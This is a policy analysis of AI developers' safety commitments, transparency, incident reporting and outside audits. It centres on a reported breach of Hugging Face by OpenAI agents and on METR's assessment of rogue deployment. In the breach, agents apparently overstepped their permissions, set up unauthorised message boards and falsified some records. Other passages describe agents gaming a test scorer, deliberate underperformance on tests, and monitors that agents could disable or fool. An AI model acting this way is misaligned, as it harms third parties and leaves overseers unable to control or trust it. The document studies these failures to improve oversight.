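| Developer and date of revision | What the company changed | Does it depend on rivals? | Did the company tell readers? |
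|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Yes | Yes, in its changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models when deciding on deployment | Yes | At most in part |
| Meta, April 2026 | It may release a model that tested as high-risk if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | No | Yes, in its changelog |

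These passages concern safeguards and release, whereas Anthropic had also promised to stop training. Meta's change may be smaller than it looks, because under its older policy, staff were also supposed to reduce high risks to moderate levels. The new policy is stricter in requiring strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks.

Clauses that depend on what rivals do can reinforce one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own safeguards, and Google DeepMind can then argue that its next model adds less risk because the existing risk is already higher. Each company would be acting within its policy, even though the policies were supposed to prevent this outcome.

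### When is it reasonable to change a promise?

Some changes to safety commitments are justified, because a company that could never revise its framework would have to keep using tests it knew were poor. In 2023 Anthropic committed to test its models thoroughly every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, after finding that the schedule made staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that its most recent tests had finished three days late.

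The argument about rivals is harder to judge. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to wait, suppose one binds itself to wait and the other knows it. If releasing alone is worth 3, the rival does better by waiting, which is worth 4, so both wait. If releasing alone is worth 5, the rival releases and the developer that kept its word gets nothing. Anthropic assumes something closer to the second case. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that is right, and the companies may not know either.

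A pledge that a company can rewrite at any time doesn't bind anyone, and it wouldn't reassure even a rival that would be glad to wait. Fixed promises can have serious drawbacks too, so a company that wants both flexibility and trust has to make changes to its pledges easy to see.

Keeping the old rule can also make a company less honest. Williams and Freund point out that if declaring a model dangerous would force an expensive pause, the company has a reason to conclude that the model isn't dangerous. Dropping the required pause removes that incentive, but then outsiders lose much of their reason to care about the declaration.

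### A duty to list every change

Some AI developers must already explain changes to their safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

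A company can meet these duties without identifying individual changes. Microsoft explained its new schedule as a way to "align with regulatory obligations". That may well be a sufficient justification, but readers can't learn from it that six months had become twelve. If Microsoft meant the EU's yearly minimum, it weakened a voluntary promise in response to a less strict legal requirement. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. There are too few revisions to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it made companies more open.

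Changes to safety commitments are a more serious problem now that SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks. A developer that expects to miss a commitment has a legal reason to loosen it first. An auditor who then checks the company against the new text will find nothing wrong.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the list would have had 86 entries. Making it would have taken very little work compared with writing the policy, and a regulator could have checked a random sample of entries against the old and new versions of the policy.

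Zhu suggests that a redlined version would also satisfy the duty. That works for small revisions, but in a comprehensive rewrite nearly every line would be marked, and readers would still have to work out which edits mattered. A list of changes would be more useful, although companies might leave out those they considered immaterial. The law would therefore need to define "material", which SB 53 doesn't.

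Readers also need the earlier versions to check a list of changes. Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal duties, and the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents, so nobody could check the changelog against them. A duty to list changes would work only if companies also had to keep every earlier version available.

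## Do companies' safety reports match what happened?

Outsiders can sometimes compare a developer's system cards and incident reports with what happened. They have found that some developers publish nothing about an important subject, some draw conclusions their own tests don't support, and some describe an incident late or leave out part of it.

These faults can occur separately. An incident report may be late but completely accurate, and a system card published on launch day may contain a badly argued conclusion.

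### What developers don't publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. Their latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it. Most indicators reward a company for disclosing information, whether or not it is favourable.

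The average score was about 41. It had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so the companies appear to have lost most of that gain in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each.

Changes to the index may explain some of the fall. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But adding companies can't explain why OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Stricter criteria can't explain every loss either, because in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, and in 2025 it didn't.

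A low score on the index may also partly reflect that a company did not write its own report. Companies that wrote one scored considerably higher, and for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

The companies published many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Such overlap would make a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

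Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than these five do. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation. Its models are also not among the most capable, so it probably has fewer secrets to protect.

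Developers publish even less about the safety of AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, in which a Cambridge-led team examined 30 prominent agents using information available at the end of 2025. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing data for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

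The team looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing public for about 15% of the total. Developers published much less about safety, leaving out 43% of the safety information for chat agents and 64% for agents that work in a web browser, which also act with the least human supervision.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that developers concentrate on the underlying model and say little about the agent they build by adding tools, memory and instructions to it. OpenAI has since produced good evidence that the difference matters. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a new test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The same model can therefore behave very differently in two products, so customers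 can't judge the safety of either one from a system card that covers only the model.

### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025 several developers released a model weeks before they published its safety report, or didn't plan to publish one.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
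| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card planned | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

The companies didn't always accept that they were late. Google called its March version experimental. OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and it said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate system card because it wasn't a frontier model. These distinctions are reasonable up to a point, since a minor update may not need a full set of new tests. But the developer decides what counts as experimental, limited or minor, and people who used these models in the first weeks didn't have the safety evidence.

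Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a delay like xAI's could break the law in California.

### Conclusions that the tests don't support

In June 2025 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the tests of dangerous abilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He thought most companies were technically meeting their White House commitments, but he was harsher about these reports and concluded that they mostly didn't support the companies' claims about safety. The models often did well on the tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why such results were reassuring, especially for biology and hacking. He also thought the companies' methods underestimated what the models could do.

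A reader also needs to know whether the company chose its danger threshold before it saw the result. If it chose the threshold afterwards, it could report that three successive models solved 60%, 75% and 90% of a set of hacking problems, and conclude each time that the model was below the threshold.

A badly supported claim can still be true if the company's scientists have good reasons they keep private, but an outsider can't tell those scientists from ones who have no good reasons.

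Outside tests can also differ from a company's own results for innocent reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following April, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the released version and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version that could use more computing power, and may have used a different selection of problems. Its figure may have been accurate for that version, but it was a poor description of the product customers received. A safety score can mislead in the same way if the company tests one version and releases another.

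Sometimes outsiders support a company's conclusion. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. The review is more informative than a simple endorsement because readers learn which parts of the reasoning to trust.

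OpenAI's hundredfold improvement could also still leave many agents misbehaving. If half of all agents would misbehave without ChatGPT's software and instructions, a hundredfold fall would leave one in 200, or 100 agents in a test with 20,000. The starting rate and the number of agents are invented, but the tests behind the Hugging Face attack did involve tens of thousands of agents. Whether the improvement is enough depends on how many agents a company runs and how much damage one of them can do.

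In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help an attacker. It ran only one test per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. MeriTalk reports that the GAO acknowledged this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots.

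### When did OpenAI know?

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of incident reporting because the developer, the victim and outside investigators have all described it. Hugging Face was the first to do so, announcing on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

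How long OpenAI took to tell the public depends on the date one counts from. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Days until OpenAI's statement on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | 56 |
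| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | 24 |
| 5 July | Security staff found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | 16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion | 5 |
| 19 July | A new alert made OpenAI investigate its agents | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | 1 |

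Counting from 20 July, OpenAI was quick. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. Counting from late May, it took eight weeks. The first three rows concern earlier behaviour, though, and the main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. (Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected.)

It is also unclear what it means for a company to "know" something. On 27 June the security staff worked out that agents in a test were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Agents then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the break-in began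 four days later.

The information had therefore reached somebody at OpenAI before the attack, but not the people who could have acted on it. This is a problem for any law that gives companies a set period to report an incident after they "discover" it. That period starts much earlier if an engineer's knowledge counts than if only a manager's does.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI describes the 27 June alert in the technical report but leaves it out of the 16-event timeline in the shorter post. The timeline gives 19 July as the date when OpenAI detected suspicious activity, so someone who read only the timeline would think the company noticed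 the problem much later than it did. The shorter post does mention what the team saw in May, however, so OpenAI didn't conceal that there had been earlier signs.

OpenAI also changed its description of the models. On 21 July it said that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the second model an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model can be more capable without being larger, but "pre-release" suggests a product that customers will soon be able to buy.

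Customers had a reason to care, because OpenAI was about to launch a model called Astra. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later said Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI adds in its technical report that agents running on another unreleased model, in the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stresses that this model was trained differently in the final stages, but a customer might still want to know that the two models are related.

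Dubach argues that public reporting fails when a company silently changes a claim, not when it issues corrections like these. That seems right, because a company must publish before it is certain of everything if its report is to help anyone, and its first account will therefore often contain mistakes. Readers can cope with these mistakes if the company dates each correction and says what it got wrong.

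### OpenAI's account and METR's

METR published its own findings on the same day as OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, though it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

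They confirmed much of OpenAI's account. Both organisations found that the internal model did most of the damage. METR estimated that it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Both also blamed tasks that the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

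Hugging Face provided another check. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, Hugging Face said that the name of an OpenAI computer system had appeared in its own investigation. The two companies had found the same connection separately, although this account comes from OpenAI's report.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked. In its technical report, OpenAI treats the attack mainly as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually make that check. In its shorter post, OpenAI gives an explanation closer to METR's, saying that some agents carried on for days after finding the right answer.

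If agents want the answers, a developer can keep the answers out of their reach. That won't be enough if agents want to fool the scorer, and the developer then also has to worry about whether its records are accurate. METR found that agents had put false entries in roughly 7% of the records it examined, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot.

OpenAI also calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The full combination may have been unusual, but at least one part of it had happened before. Researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar message boards in incidents at other companies. OpenAI's own data shows that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, though the company still describes them as rare.

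METR could confirm what the agents did much better than what OpenAI knew. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope also left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the way it had investigated the attack. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm its claims. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word for the most embarrassing dates in the table, those in May, June and early July. (Since they make OpenAI look worse, it had little reason to invent them.)

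METR's findings have other weaknesses. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse the records, and it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that the report notes every important removal. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

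METR first planned to spend two days at OpenAI and worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI responded by inviting the team back twice and supplying a much broader set of records. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding, so a report written after the first two days would have been considerably less reliable, even from the same independent team.

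### Why the known cases don't give a failure rate

Nobody can use the known cases to calculate how often companies' safety reports are wrong, because those cases are only the ones that somebody found. Companies also differ in how hard they look and how much they disclose.

Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and discloses 16. Another has 60, notices few of them and discloses 6. The second developer will look much safer to anyone who compares the public lists, although it had three times as many incidents.

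Published totals are also hard to compare over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing. AI systems may be failing more often, but more people are also using them and looking for failures.

One could try to estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a company records 30 incidents, outsiders find 20 without its help, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the company's incidents. If they also found a third of all incidents, the total is about 60, and about 20 of those are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked.

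But this works only if the two lists are independent. A dramatic break-in is likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Outsiders also have almost no chance of finding an incident that never leaves the company's own systems. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI might still have made a public statement after its alert of 19 July, but nobody outside would have known to expect one.

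Companies can also miss incidents if they rely only on automatic monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38% of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest.

The lists also depend on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition covers mainly actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this. What an OpenAI team saw in May was probably a near miss. If the company had regularly collected and studied such cases, the people running its tests in July might have known about the message board.

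Even people who agree on the definition of an incident could count incidents differently. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as several because it affected more than one company, or as about 700 because that many agents took part. This makes it hard to compare the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California's investigators with the 27 it had made public, and the two lists may also have used different definitions.

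An outside body has to read a voluntary disclosure as evidence of both a company's failings and its candour. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted that it had ignored warnings. Without the report, outsiders might never have heard about the alert of 27 June. OpenAI deserves some credit for this candour, though less than if it had disclosed an incident that no outsider had noticed.

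## Can outside assessors make company reports dependable?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a third-party assessment, a check of a developer's claims by people the developer doesn't employ. An audit is an assessment of this kind that uses a stated standard. A company that mentions "independent experts" in an announcement tells readers very little unless it also explains what the experts saw and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing a bad result.

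### Following one claim through an assessment

Suppose a developer claims that its new model stays below its danger threshold for hacking. Its safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it can break into a practice computer network in at least 10% of attempts. The developer reports a rate of 2% and hires an assessor to check. (The numbers are invented.)

The assessor first needs a standard, and the obvious one is the developer's own 10% threshold. With it, the assessor can check whether the developer followed its rules, but not whether the rules are adequate. The developer may have set the threshold far too high, or raised it from 1% last month. To judge the threshold, the assessor would need different evidence, such as how much damage a criminal could do with a model that succeeds one time in ten.

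The assessor also needs access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside assessors have mostly tested models through an external connection, much as a customer would. That may be enough to measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but it doesn't show what the model can reach inside the company or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved there.

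Company records can fill some of these gaps, but a reassuring overall figure may leave out the most important cases. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Next, the assessor runs its own tests. If the model fails to break in on all 20 attempts, that is weaker support for the developer's claim than it may seem, because a model with a true success rate of 10%, exactly at the threshold, would also fail all 20 about one time in eight. Even if the true rate is only 2%, a criminal who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

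A model might also hold back during a test. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI had prompted the model to do so, so the result doesn't show how it usually behaves.

An assessor has to word its finding carefully. "We found no sign that the model exceeds the threshold" is weaker than "the model is below the threshold", but a company may be tempted to quote the first as if it were the second.

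Sometimes an assessor gets the company to change its argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. It also promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Readers could compare METR's first opinion with its later one, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly corrected the report and added an endorsement.

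The developer may be able to hide a bad finding at the publication stage. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from announcing nothing to publishing a detailed report of the methods and evidence. An agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and disclose only the assessment's purpose and dates, which would leave readers unable to tell whether the result was good or bad.

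When an outside assessor finds a problem, the developer can fix it, dispute the finding or launch the model anyway. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's internal agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. They recommend that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They suggest later adding a government body as a last resort.

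### Four ways to organise the checking

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes the most modest design, a compliance review in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. In the simplest version, the company chooses and pays the reviewer, shows it the relevant records and decides how much of the result to publish.

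A reviewer can say with reasonable certainty whether the hacking test took place before launch and whether the right manager saw the score. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will also check developers' compliance with frameworks they wrote themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious audit of the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice partly tests whether the rules are adequate, although best practice in a young industry may still be poor.

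Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can examine the company more broadly. The leading developers should aim for this soon.
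- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would require auditors to take still less on trust, but are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-2 audit could find that its practices are very poor. If only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, every audit that anyone can do today leaves open the possibility that the company fooled the auditor.

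Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Charnock and colleagues think these evaluators should see roughly what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from the report, but not findings just because it dislikes them.

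Other industries already have outside inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors work for the government, while evaluators at AI companies are there at the developer's invitation.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give the government a larger part. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets companies make value judgements that belong to voters. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set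 requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations. The government audits the regulators against its chosen outcomes. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system might regulate.)

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | The developer | The developer | Records of whether it followed its framework | The developer, in the simplest version |
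| Frontier audit | Usually the developer, under standard terms that stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | Usually the developer, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives | Models, training, governance records and staff, depending on the assurance level | Auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted report; the board gets the full one |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | Varies; no payment may depend on the findings | Roughly what the developer's own risk assessors see | The evaluator, after limited redactions |
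| Licensed private regulator | The developer, from those the government licenses | The developer | What the regulator requires, possibly including automatic samples of activity | The government could settle this in the licence |

A government could combine these designs, because they solve different problems. It could license the assessors and require them to work inside the company and state an assurance level. Only Hadfield and Clark's design clearly gives the public a say in what counts as safe enough.

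Their design works best when a government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, for example, the government can count accidents and take away the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many. Catastrophes are too rare for the government to tell from them which regulators are strict, so developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one. The government could count something more frequent, such as escapes by AI agents during tests, but then it would depend on companies noticing and reporting them.

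### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published one of the most extensive outside assessments so far, covering February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

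The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

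METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to get through a difficult test, which is much closer to the overreach METR had described than to a bid for power. The report had identified a real weakness, but it didn't prevent the attack. Its warning was a general one about four companies, so OpenAI's on-call staff couldn't use it to decide what to do about a particular message board.

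METR also saw much more of one company than of the others. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, testing part of the system that monitors the company's agents. The researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. All four companies answered a detailed questionnaire that METR designed, but a questionnaire can't reveal a weakness the company doesn't know about.

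Some of METR's reasoning relied on taking companies at their word. Part of its case for monitoring was that agents reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so a monitor can read their thinking. The companies said they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, since such training might have made it a less reliable guide to what the agents were doing. A company could truthfully say this and still have trained the reasoning by accident. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a technical error led it to reward a model partly for the content of its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

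METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report. However, it removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where evidence is missing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with continuing access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too.

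Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

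Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The statement "Anthropic works with independent evaluators" applies to all three tiers, so readers need to know which tier a result came from.

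OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November were with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives assessors the resources it thinks each assessment needs, whereas employee-like access would let them look around more freely. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman's pledge, and didn't mention the pledge.

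The four assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it will do less to help outsiders judge OpenAI's reports.

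Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning, and nobody wrote it down. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from unfounded gossip, but it could also keep some of the most useful evidence from the public.

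Both companies could probably use these arrangements to meet the Accord's December deadline for hiring an outside auditor. A harder test will come when an assessor wants to publish something the company would rather keep private.

### Who should write the common standard?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. Common standards would make it easier to compare assessments of different companies. If every assessor had to make at least 200 attempts at the same hacking test with the same tools, a developer couldn't get a better score by choosing an easier version.

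But the companies would help write the rules that assessors hold them to. This is a problem, as Hadfield and Clark describe, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice even when the threshold looks technical.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies after a series of accounting scandals. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. An industry body could still work out how to run a hacking test, since its members know most about that, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how good at hacking a model can be before its developer has to withhold it.

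### Dependence on the company

Some AI evaluators take money from the companies they assess, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did before the trial. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

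METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't do this work unless developers give it access. An assessor may soften a criticism to keep that access, just as it might to keep a fee.

A developer that chooses its own assessors could also keep hiring them until one finds nothing, then publish only that result. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of four assessors independently has a 30% chance of missing it. The model has a 30% chance of passing if somebody else assigns one assessor, but a 76% chance if the developer can try up to four. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between developers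 and auditors. Developers would also have to disclose every assessment they commission, including any they cut short.

### Secrecy

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets or expose weaknesses to attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote testing, because evaluators can use company computers in a secure room and leave sensitive documents there. Evaluators can also agree not to join a competitor for about a year.

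Lawsuits are harder to guard against. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer may therefore prefer that nobody write a frank report. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that refuses them avoids this risk. A legal duty to accept assessment would remove that advantage.

Even narrow redactions can keep readers from checking an important conclusion. Anthropic can ask METR to leave out details of model architecture, but METR relied partly on architecture when it argued in the Frontier Risk Report that monitors could read agents' reasoning. Without those details, readers would have to trust METR's judgement on that point. That is still better than relying on the company alone, particularly if METR explains how much of the argument it had to withhold.

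### Few experts and unreliable tests

Few people can assess the most advanced models, and the same organisations are involved repeatedly. METR is working inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI and investigated the Hugging Face attack. It has a good record, but any blind spot in its methods would affect its work at both companies. Assessors with more staff, such as Accenture, could ease the shortage but may have commercial ties to developers. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical, so they would prefer evaluators to disclose and manage those connections.

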